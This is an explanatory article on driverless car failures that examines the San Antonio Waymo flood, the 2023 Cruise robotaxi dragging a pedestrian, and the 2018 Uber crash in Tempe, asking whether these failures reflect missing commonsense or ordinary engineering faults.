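# Driverless car failures that look inhuman, and whether they show missing commonsense

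## How a driverless car decides, and what commonsense means in driving

A driverless car drives on public roads with no human ready to take over. Most in service are taxis. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and other cities. Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system, or ADS.

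The safety record looks good. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on comparable roads. But the cars also make mistakes that hardly look like a human driver's. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt.

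The sensors detected the water, so the failure came somewhere between detecting it and choosing what to do about it. Two explanations are possible, and they would look the same to a bystander. The software may not have represented what deep water does to a car, which would be a gap in its knowledge of the world. Or it may have represented this, but a badly set threshold produced "slow down" when the right answer was "stop", which would be a fairly ordinary engineering fault.

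### Driverless vehicles and supervised ones

Public discussion of these mistakes tends to mix two kinds of car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for telling them apart, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver constantly watches the road and corrects it. A driverless car in the strict sense is a Level 4 car, in which the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving and copes with its own failures, so anyone on board is a passenger.

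A Level 4 ADS drives only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 5 ADS has no such limits. SAE's committee advises against the word "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to a car that only assists its driver.

The cars that people can buy still need a human to supervise them. According to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page that the US accident investigator updated in April 2026, current consumer vehicles have no more than partial automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software has been the main source of confusion. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it was concerned about an implied level of autonomy that did not fit a Level 2 system. Tesla's taxis add to the confusion because one brand name covers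 both supervised and unsupervised cars. In California, a Tesla Robotaxi had Level 2 software and a licensed driver at the wheel, according to 32cars.ru's *Tesla Robotaxi service requires human oversight, not fully autonomous* (2026). In Texas, the company certified its own robotaxis as Level 4 in May 2026, according to Singh's *Tesla Self-Certifies Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles in Texas* (2026).

The distinction between supervised and driverless cars affects what an anecdote can prove. In an essay for the journal *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a Tesla owner whose car kept braking hard at one spot for no visible reason. The owner eventually noticed a billboard there with a picture of a sheriff holding up a stop sign. This is a good example of a vision system mistaking a picture for the real thing, but it comes from a supervised car. A driverless taxi that also measures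 distances by laser and carries a detailed map may not share this weakness, though it may have others.

### Passing a double-parked van

Suppose a driverless car turns onto a city street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van is stopped in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Most people would drive around the van and soon forget it, but the ADS gets past it in stages.

It starts with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares their strengths. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives the van's shape and position. Cameras pick up color and lettering, here the flashing lights and the courier's logo. Radar measures speed, here zero, and keeps working in fog and heavy rain. The car also has a detailed map of the street. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a sort of memory, which lets the onboard computer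 focus on whatever is new, such as the van, which is not on the map.

Perception, the task of working out what is there, turns all this into a list of objects: one van, stationary, about eight meters long. The list leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the van is parked or is the last vehicle in a queue for a red light. Pulling out around a queue would be a serious mistake. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless car division, trained a neural network to tell the two apart, as VentureBeat's *Here's how Cruise's autonomous cars navigate double-parked cars* recounts. The network kept a memory of earlier moments, so it could accumulate evidence as the car approached, and it combined sensor data with the map's information on lanes and parking. Digital Trends' *How Cruise Self-Driving Cars Navigate Double-Parked Vehicles* lists some of the clues, including hazard lights, how long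 the vehicle has been standing, and whether it is a type that often double-parks. Motional, another developer, had a similar problem. Its sensors could track a vehicle coming up fast from behind and classify it as a car or a truck, but they did not establish whether it was an emergency vehicle or somebody in a hurry, so Motional added another network to supply that context.

Prediction means working out what everything around the car will do next. The van might pull away, its driver might step out from behind it, and an oncoming car might leave a gap. These predictions can depend on knowing *why* a vehicle has stopped. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A garbage truck and a delivery truck of the same size, at the same speed and in the same place in the lane, can block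 one of those streets in exactly the same way. The garbage truck will stop again every few yards, so a sensible driver takes the first side street. The delivery truck probably won't stop again soon, so it makes sense to stay behind it.

The car then plans, which means choosing what to do. It can wait, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the center line. One way to choose is to rank written rules. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the top rule keeps the car's position outside a 10-by-4-meter rectangle around every other vehicle. A rule against crossing the solid line on the right ranks next, and a rule against crossing the dashed line on the left ranks below that. In one simulated scene, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car is moving too fast to stop, so it uses a gap in the left lane. In another, traffic fills that gap, but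 the car is moving slowly enough to stop and does so. When the other vehicle is double-parked and leaves some room, the car passes without leaving its lane.

Planners also need a default for unclear cases. According to Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes*, the developer nuTonomy had its cars wait behind a stationary vehicle on the assumption that it had stopped only for a moment. This default rarely hurts anyone, but if the vehicle is making a delivery, the waiting car can hold up traffic until the delivery is done.

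Suppose an onboard computer fails while the car is alongside the van. At Level 4 nobody is there to take the wheel, so the ADS must carry out a fallback maneuver, a pre-set response such as pulling over or stopping in the lane. The maneuver ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in a traffic lane can meet that definition, and so can carefully pulling onto the shoulder. Nearing the edge of the operational design domain can also trigger the maneuver, but the ADS itself must determine that the edge is near. SAE's committee lists flooded roads among the conditions in which even a Level 5 vehicle might have to pull over and wait. To do that, the software must both detect the water and treat it as a reason to stop.

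The last resort is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. For the van, an assistant might look through the cameras, see that nobody is in the driver's seat, and suggest a path around it. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests from the ADS rather than watching the cars continuously, and the ADS can reject their answers. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over, which an assistant recognizes as an empty bag. Assistants can't help if the ADS classes a strange scene as an ordinary one, because it then sends no request.

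### Written rules and learned models

Over a decade or so, engineers have greatly shifted the boundary between what they write and what the system learns. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012), an early attempt to use written knowledge, starts with a case similar to the van, in which a truck blocks a street while people unload furniture from it. A human driver crosses the continuous line or creeps along the sidewalk, but a car that follows French traffic law to the letter must wait until the truck leaves. The paper proposed describing such situations formally so that software could work out when to relax a rule.

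The problem is that somebody has to foresee the situations. Google's car team acknowledged this in Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015), calling it "not feasible" to teach a car to handle every possible situation. Developers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. A car that drives enough miles meets one of these every day, and usually one that nobody had listed.

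Cruise's treatment of double-parking was typical of an intermediate stage. A learned network classified the vehicle as parked or not, and a conventional control algorithm then worked out the path using an explicit model of how the system behaves. Waymo also used to have many specialized models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but has since merged them into a few large ones.

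Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer design. A fast component combines the camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and other features of the scene. A slower component is a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Waymo built it with Google's Gemini and tuned it on driving data. Both components feed another network that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. The full-size models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Perception, prediction and most of planning are now learned from data.

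Written limits remain in the operational design domain, which people set, and in a separate check on every path before the car follows it. Waymo describes this check as a hard backstop that tests each path against physical constraints and traffic law, but it also uses learned methods, so it does not rely on written limits alone.

The vision-language model matters most in rare situations. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lane beside it may be clear, so geometry alone would let the car through, but the model can send a signal that prompts the ADS to turn around or take another route. Flood water poses much the same problem because it is a smooth, empty surface where the road should be. Waymo published this account about four months before the San Antonio flood, so having a component for unusual scenes evidently doesn't guarantee the right response to one. Waymo also concedes that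 such models are too slow to control the car directly and are weak at spatial reasoning when used alone.

Some rivals, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, have gone further and are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial reason to take this view, because stricter standards favor the company with the longest record. Still, errors in a large network can be harder to diagnose, because an engineer can find a written rule that causes an error, but there may be no short explanation for one that the network causes.

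Researchers are trying to put the reasons for driving decisions into words. *DriveFoundry* (2026) pairs a driving scene with a decision, such as keeping the lane and stopping, a written justification, and follow-up questions. In one scene, an SUV is in the next lane at a red light, and one of the questions is what might explain the SUV stopping suddenly. The explanations given are the signal, a queue, and a pedestrian hidden from view, who is "a possibility to check, not an observed fact". This is close to what Brooks does when he looks at a stopped truck. It is harder to establish whether a written reason actually caused the car's action.

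### What commonsense means on the road

Mitchell's short 2019 essay for the magazine *Aeon* has become a standard statement of the problem. The Next Web republished it in 2021 as *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*. The essay never mentions Tesla, and the headline shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of car. Mitchell asks the reader to imagine rounding a curve and finding something in the road. Drivers go straight over a torn paper bag but steer around broken glass. They stop for a dog and keep going toward a flock of pigeons, because the pigeons will fly off. They may drive through a pile of snow but steer around a snowman.

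The snowman is the best of these examples because it is made of snow, like the pile. A car that could recognize only snow would treat the two alike, and one that could recognize only shapes might mistake the snowman for a pedestrian and wait for it to cross. A human driver knows that the snowman will not walk and that somebody took the trouble to build it.

Mitchell defines commonsense as broad knowledge about the world together with the ability to adapt it to new circumstances. Much of it rests on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or learn very early. Between two and five months, babies show that they expect hidden objects to keep existing and colliding objects not to pass through each other. By about 15 months they have a basic grasp of what another person can and cannot see, and by 18 months they can recognize that somebody needs help. Most of this knowledge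 never gets written down, which Mitchell considers a major and possibly fatal obstacle to putting it into machines by hand. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Yejin Choi likewise sees fundamental limits in using formal logic for commonsense, and is more hopeful about reasoning through language.

For driving, it is useful to divide commonsense into three parts:

- **Physical:** what objects and substances do. Water has a depth that its surface hides. Wet concrete looks like pavement but will not carry a car until it sets.
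- **Practical:** what things are for. A hose across the street is probably feeding water to a fire. A car could snap a strip of plastic tape without a scratch, but the tape is there to keep it out.
- **Social:** what people are doing and why. Someone who waves at a car may be directing it, thanking it, warning it or hailing a taxi.

Core knowledge covers some of the physical part of commonsense and the beginnings of the social part. It does not include the practical part, such as knowing what a cordon is, which people learn from living among others. Even adults don't have all of commonsense, and many misjudge the depth of water.

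Some situations require several of these parts at once. Brooks notes that a police officer may direct a car onto the sidewalk to get around an obstacle, and the car should then go, although driving there is normally illegal. If the person waving is a delivery driver who only wants the car to stop honking, it should probably stay where it is. The gesture could be identical in both cases, but the person's authority and purpose differ.

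Mitchell expected that neither more training data nor more explicit rules would solve the problem. The essay describes the AI of its day, which learned patterns from examples labeled by people. A model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures has at least been trained on descriptions of hoses and cordons, so the essay no longer describes all the AI in a 2026 car. The typical error has changed too. Mitchell worried mainly about cars that brake for obstacles no human would stop for and get hit from behind, whereas the San Antonio car failed to stop for an obstacle it had detected.

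### Four questions for every failure

A strange failure on video invites a quick verdict about what the car did or did not understand. Four questions slow the verdict down.

1. **What did the car detect?** A car that never registered an obstacle has a perception problem, which may come from a dirty lens as easily as from missing knowledge. Sometimes even the company is not sure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or", for cars that drove into freeway construction zones at speed: the software failed to recognize the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

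2. **What did it choose?** If detection worked, the fault lies in prediction, in planning, or in a fallback maneuver that ran as designed in the wrong place. Outsiders often have little to go on. On the form for the San Antonio flood, the field for the cause is blank.

3. **What does a typical human do there?** The comparison is with ordinary drivers, who get distracted and sometimes drive into floods, and not with an ideal one. An error that people make every week is weak evidence of an inhuman mind, however odd it looks with nobody at the wheel.

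4. **Does the repair cover variants of the situation?** Many repairs arrive through a software recall, a formal filing with NHTSA that declares a safety defect and its remedy, often an update. After the flood, Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times when they were likely to flood. That can prevent a repeat without the ADS having learned anything about water. Mitchell raises the same worry about AI tests modeled on infant psychology: a program trained to pass them may lack the general ability that lets a baby pass without training. A better sign would be a car that, after a failure in one flood, stops at a different depth, on a slow street, on a dry day when a water main has burst.

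## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped with her underneath, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise was then Waymo's main American rival. Earlier that year, one Cruise car had driven into wet concrete, and another had hit an articulated bus after mispredicting how the bus would move. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* covers the prediction fault.

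Outsiders know far more about this crash than about the San Antonio flood. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) then filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and both firms relied largely on Cruise's data and staff. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024) recommends assuming that both reports show the company in the best light possible. Even so, they contain much that is unflattering to Cruise.

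### Seventeen seconds on 5th Street

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise had named Panini, was waiting at a red light on Market Street with nobody on board. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection toward a crosswalk on the far side, where pedestrians had a don't-walk signal. A woman stepped into the crosswalk anyway. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, entered the Nissan's lane and stopped there because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

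The times in the table come from Exponent and are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Koopman read the two lowest speeds before the impact off Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
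| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
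| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a fault and begins to stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The robotaxi's perception worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Its lidar detected her more than 38 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit her, and its automated driving system correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her along the sidewalk and across the street. The system also correctly predicted that she would clear the robotaxi's lane in time.

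The trouble began in planning. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths the ADS predicted for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner checked only whether each path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. It did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman, or where she might land if it did. After the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently sped up.

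The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then on its roof, while it swerved left over the center line and back to the right. During this time, the ADS began to lose track of her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact, then treated her as an "unknown object" that it did not track accurately. It braked because something was in the road directly ahead, but the robotaxi slowed by only half a mile an hour before its bumper hit her.

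### Why the car pulled over

After any collision, Cruise's collision detection subsystem chose a fallback maneuver. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. The possible maneuvers included an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it drove to the edge of the road and parked.

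The subsystem sorted everything a car might hit into two classes. One was motor vehicles and other large objects. The other was vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles, and it included everything else, identified or not. The subsystem therefore treated the unknown object in front of the robotaxi as a person, and Exponent concluded that losing the correct label did not affect what the car did after the impact. This is surprising because on video the car seems unable to recognize a human being.

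The subsystem got the pedestrian's position wrong. It used tracking data from just before the impact to determine which part of the car had been hit. The car's lidar sensors had a poor view of anything low and close to the bumper, and could detect only one of her legs, which was raised and bent out toward the next lane. The recorded position was therefore off to one side. The subsystem logged a side impact, which it ranked as less serious than a frontal one, and selected the outermost lane stop.

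The robotaxi should not have started that maneuver, because it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the curb. But its map mislabeled the lane's outer edge, so the automated driving system classified the spot as unacceptable and, after less than a tenth of a second at a standstill, the car moved off to find a better one. It would have stayed where it was if the subsystem had logged a frontal impact, and probably also if the map had been correct.

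The rule makes sense for the collisions its designers presumably had in mind. After another car scrapes the side of a taxi, leaving the taxi in a traffic lane risks a second crash and holds up everyone behind it. Human drivers get much the same advice about minor collisions. Cruise also had a reason to keep its cars moving, because the city had complained for months about robotaxis stalling in the street. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design.

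But the rule assumed that a person struck by the side of a car ends up beside it, not in front of the wheels or under the floor. That is usually true, but nothing else in the ADS caught this exception. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on the left side the whole time. The ADS briefly detected them once she was under the car, but it neither classified nor tracked them.

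### What finally stopped it

Cruise had programmed the maneuver to continue for up to 100 feet, or one full block, while the car looked for a place to pull over. It ended after 20 feet because of another misdiagnosis. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and one of her legs was at the left rear wheel, which began to turn at a different rate from the others. According to technology writer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems flagged this as a failed wheel speed sensor.

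The ADS could no longer trust its wheel sensors, so it entered what Cruise called a degraded state and began to stop. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that Cruise defines that state as "gradually slowing to a stop", and the car took another three seconds. The ADS never established that a person was underneath the car. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped when it did.

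### The recall and the end of the service

On November 2, 2023, Cruise filed a software recall, number 23E-086, for all 950 automated driving systems running the driverless software. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. According to the filing, the robotaxi "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident" with the update. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new version reaches that decision, and the cause of the defect is listed only as "NR", for not reported.

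A repair that handles a replay of the original crash passes the easiest test. Cruise's update might also handle a cyclist under the rear axle or a child whom another car knocks down from the opposite side, but the public documents don't show whether it would. Driverless service on public roads never tested this either, because Cruise installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and never resumed that service.

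Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the problem would cause one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, based on three weeks of simulation and a review of old driving data. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision by then was between about 5% and 39%. The company may have been unlucky, or the estimate may have been too low. Vogt's description of the crash as an "edge case" looks less reassuring at scale, because a fleet with the same defect could be expected to have between 3 and 27 of these collisions in 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet has driven.

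The recall also did not address the earlier part of the crash. In October 2023, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, describes a review of 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of them with injuries, and in each case the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the investigation partly because of the recall and partly because Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads. It did not rule on whether a car should brake when a pedestrian in the next lane is about to get hit.

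Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the following morning. When Cruise briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, however, its staff played a video over a failing internet connection and did not mention the dragging, while press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped at once. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede its investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Chapman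 (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash that led*, reported that NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Vogt left, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business because of the time and resources it would need (GM (2024)).

### Koopman's analysis

Exponent found no sensor, computer or software fault that contributed to the crash. A technician had recalibrated the right front camera that morning, and tests had confirmed that it worked. Koopman argues that this shows why looking for such faults is not enough. The parts worked as intended, but the design was not good enough for the situation. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, as distinct from a defect in how a part was built or coded.

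Koopman's criticism starts well before the dragging, when the robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was walking through its lane. The car sped up because the ADS predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this conflicts with California's vehicle code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed to keep the person safe. Under that wording, Cruise could argue that it complied, since the prediction was correct and the car would have missed her. The engineering objection is stronger than the legal one, because speeding up toward a person uses up time and distance that the car will need if the person does something unexpected. If she had noticed the Nissan, for example, she might have run back the way she came.

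The sources also disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Cruise wrote in its summary of the two reports that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It calculated that the ADS needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, almost exactly when she landed in the lane. Koopman concludes that physics did not prevent a stop. This is strictly correct, but the car would have had to react almost instantly. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe, though Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

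The robotaxi had two seconds to respond between the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and her landing. The collision happened a few feet away, in full view of a camera, yet the car did not slow down and even gained a little speed. After California officials raised this at a meeting, Cruise employees complained to one another that it was unrealistic to expect a car to anticipate such a thing, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers should not decide which situations are too unreasonable to design for, particularly when one of them has just occurred. A pedestrian getting hit in the next lane is dangerous because nobody can predict where she will go. The planner could have responded sensibly without predicting her trajectory if it had a rule to brake when somebody nearby gets hit.

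Koopman also objects that Exponent judges the car by two different standards. Exponent treats the robotaxi as a machine precise enough to accelerate safely toward a woman in a crosswalk, but when the car fails to brake in time, Exponent compares it with a reasonable human driver, who could not have reacted any faster. The objection seems fair, because companies promote driverless cars partly on their wide sensor coverage and fast reactions. In this crash, the ADS had a clear view of nearly everything but braked only a quarter of a second before impact.

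To prevent such dragging, Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until it is certain where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should also wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already dragging the woman. One of them later recalled seeing her on the hood and hearing the bumps. A ten-second pause might therefore have given a human who had seen the impact the chance to keep the car still. This was not certain, because Cruise at first logged the crash as minor, apparently on information from the same remote center.

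Koopman goes further and argues that Cruise took safety drivers out of its cars too early. A safety driver could have slowed down when the woman got stuck in traffic, and would very likely have noticed running her over.

### Whether a human would have done the same

Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably also have hit the woman, because the Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It cites research in which drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and it estimates that braking to a stop from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

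This comparison slightly understates a human driver's chance of avoiding the pedestrian. Braking delays a car's arrival at the point of impact, so the car can stop short even if stopping takes longer than the time that was left before impact. By Exponent's figures, 0.78 seconds was just enough for the robotaxi, even though braking to a halt takes more than 1.1 seconds. Distance is the better measure. Going by the speeds in the report, the robotaxi was about 77 feet from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. A driver who started braking 2 seconds later would have stopped roughly 10 feet short. One who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at a much lower speed, and one who took 3 would not have braked at all before reaching her. Some drivers would therefore have avoided her, provided that they had noticed the Nissan hit her. Exponent lists several reasons why they might not have, including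 glare and the pillar beside the windshield.

Exponent is much more critical of the car for the dragging. It says an "alert and attentive" driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking. People at Cruise seem to have already agreed. At the meeting with NHTSA the next morning, someone said that the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian under the car is move. According to Luu, the participants later disagreed about who had said this, but none disputed that it was true.

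Many actual drivers are not alert or attentive, and some behave far worse. The Nissan's driver hit a woman who was standing in plain view in a crosswalk, braked only afterward, and fled. The police considered that driver most at fault. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote to colleagues that a robotaxi in the Nissan's position would probably have stopped without hitting her. West had a strong motive to believe this, but it is plausible, because the ADS had been tracking her for half a minute.

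Human drivers have dragged people too, and much farther. In February 2009, New York newspapers reported that a van had carried a man's body nearly 20 miles, from Queens to Brooklyn, after another vehicle had knocked him down. The van's driver apparently didn't know. This case shows that a human driver can do such a thing, though one case can't show how common it is.

The robotaxi still came to drag the woman in an unusual way. A human driver who drags someone unknowingly has presumably not seen them, and one who drives on knowingly is likely to be panicking, drunk or afraid of arrest. The robotaxi had tracked the woman since before she crossed the street, had her legs on camera throughout, and had no reason to flee. It is hard to imagine a sober driver with the same information pulling forward.

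The software failed to connect the pedestrian it had lost track of a moment earlier with the object it had just struck. This looks like a gap in the most basic kind of commonsense. Even the babies in Mitchell's essay expect a hidden object to go on existing, whereas Koopman writes that the robotaxi behaved as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian who had been a few feet away. The software did treat the thing it hit as a possible person, though, and it would have triggered the right response if it had recorded the point of impact correctly. A human makes the missing connection without effort, but an engineer could also write it as a rule: if a tracked person disappears near the car and the car then hits something, don't move.

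### Fallback maneuvers whose assumptions fail

Cruise's mistake illustrates a general problem with fallback maneuvers, which run when something has already gone wrong and the information they depend on is likely to be at its worst. To choose a maneuver on 5th Street, the car needed the woman's exact position at impact, when she was too low and too close for the lidar to detect properly. It also needed a correct map to decide whether to move. Maps will always contain some errors, as Koopman notes, so a maneuver that becomes dangerous when a lane edge has the wrong label needs a further safeguard.

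The term "minimal risk condition" can also mislead. Koopman stresses that nothing in SAE International's definition requires the risk to be the lowest possible. The definition concerns the risk of a crash and does not account for somebody already under the car. The robotaxi was in a stable, stopped state after 1.78 seconds and again after 8.8 seconds, so by the definition alone the second stop was as good as the first.

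One remedy is to compare the harm each mistake could do. A car that stays put unnecessarily usually blocks a lane for a few minutes, while a car that moves with somebody underneath may kill them. If the second outcome is 10,000 times as bad as the first, moving makes sense only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A car with a blind spot under its bumper cannot establish that after hitting an unidentified object that its own software classes as a possible person, but it often can after a scrape with a delivery van. Whether the car should pull over after a collision therefore depends on how certain it is where people are, which Cruise's three inputs of object, location and severity did not capture.

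Staying put isn't always safe either, for example on a railroad crossing or in front of a fire station, and San Francisco's emergency services had already complained about Cruise cars getting in their way. But it was the right choice for the woman on 5th Street, even after the dragging. When the robotaxi finally stopped, one of its tires was on her leg, and the emergency crew asked the remote assistants to keep the car still while firefighters worked to free her with heavy rescue tools.

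## Objects misread: a towed pickup, an articulated bus, a pole and the moon

Just before it hit the woman on 5th Street, the Cruise car stopped classifying her as a pedestrian and began treating her as an unknown object, which it tracked badly. A similar error contributed to the death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, five years earlier. Driverless cars have kept misreading ordinary objects since then, mostly at low speed and without injuries. Official reports explain much of what went wrong in several of these crashes.

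The car often detected the object in these failures, though people tend to explain all of them by saying it didn't see something. One way to check is to ask whether the car would have driven correctly if it had located and identified every object correctly. If so, perception was at fault. If it would still have crashed, the software lacked some knowledge of how the object behaves, or misapplied it.

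### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system was traveling at about 44 mph along a wide, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so the car was not driverless.

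According to ADS data obtained by the NTSB, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. That was plenty of time to react, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
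| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Staying still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The ADS predicted an object's path from the typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to follow the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started again as if the object had just appeared. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

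The ADS therefore lost the woman's tracking history each time it changed her label. It then needed a little time to establish that she was moving, after which it assumed that she was moving along the road, as vehicles and bicycles do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross, because the software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that somebody would cross only by extrapolating from their movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

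With a better prediction, the SUV would have had room to stop. It was still about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

This was partly a perception failure, because a correct and steady label would have helped. But a person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and a good design has to cope with some wrong labels. The worse mistake was to make the software's memory of an object depend on its label. A human driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a cyclist or somebody with a shopping cart can still see that it is moving to the right.

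The assumption about crosswalks was also a poor one for that road. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on a 500-foot stretch without a sidewalk near the crash, although a concert nearby probably raised the number.

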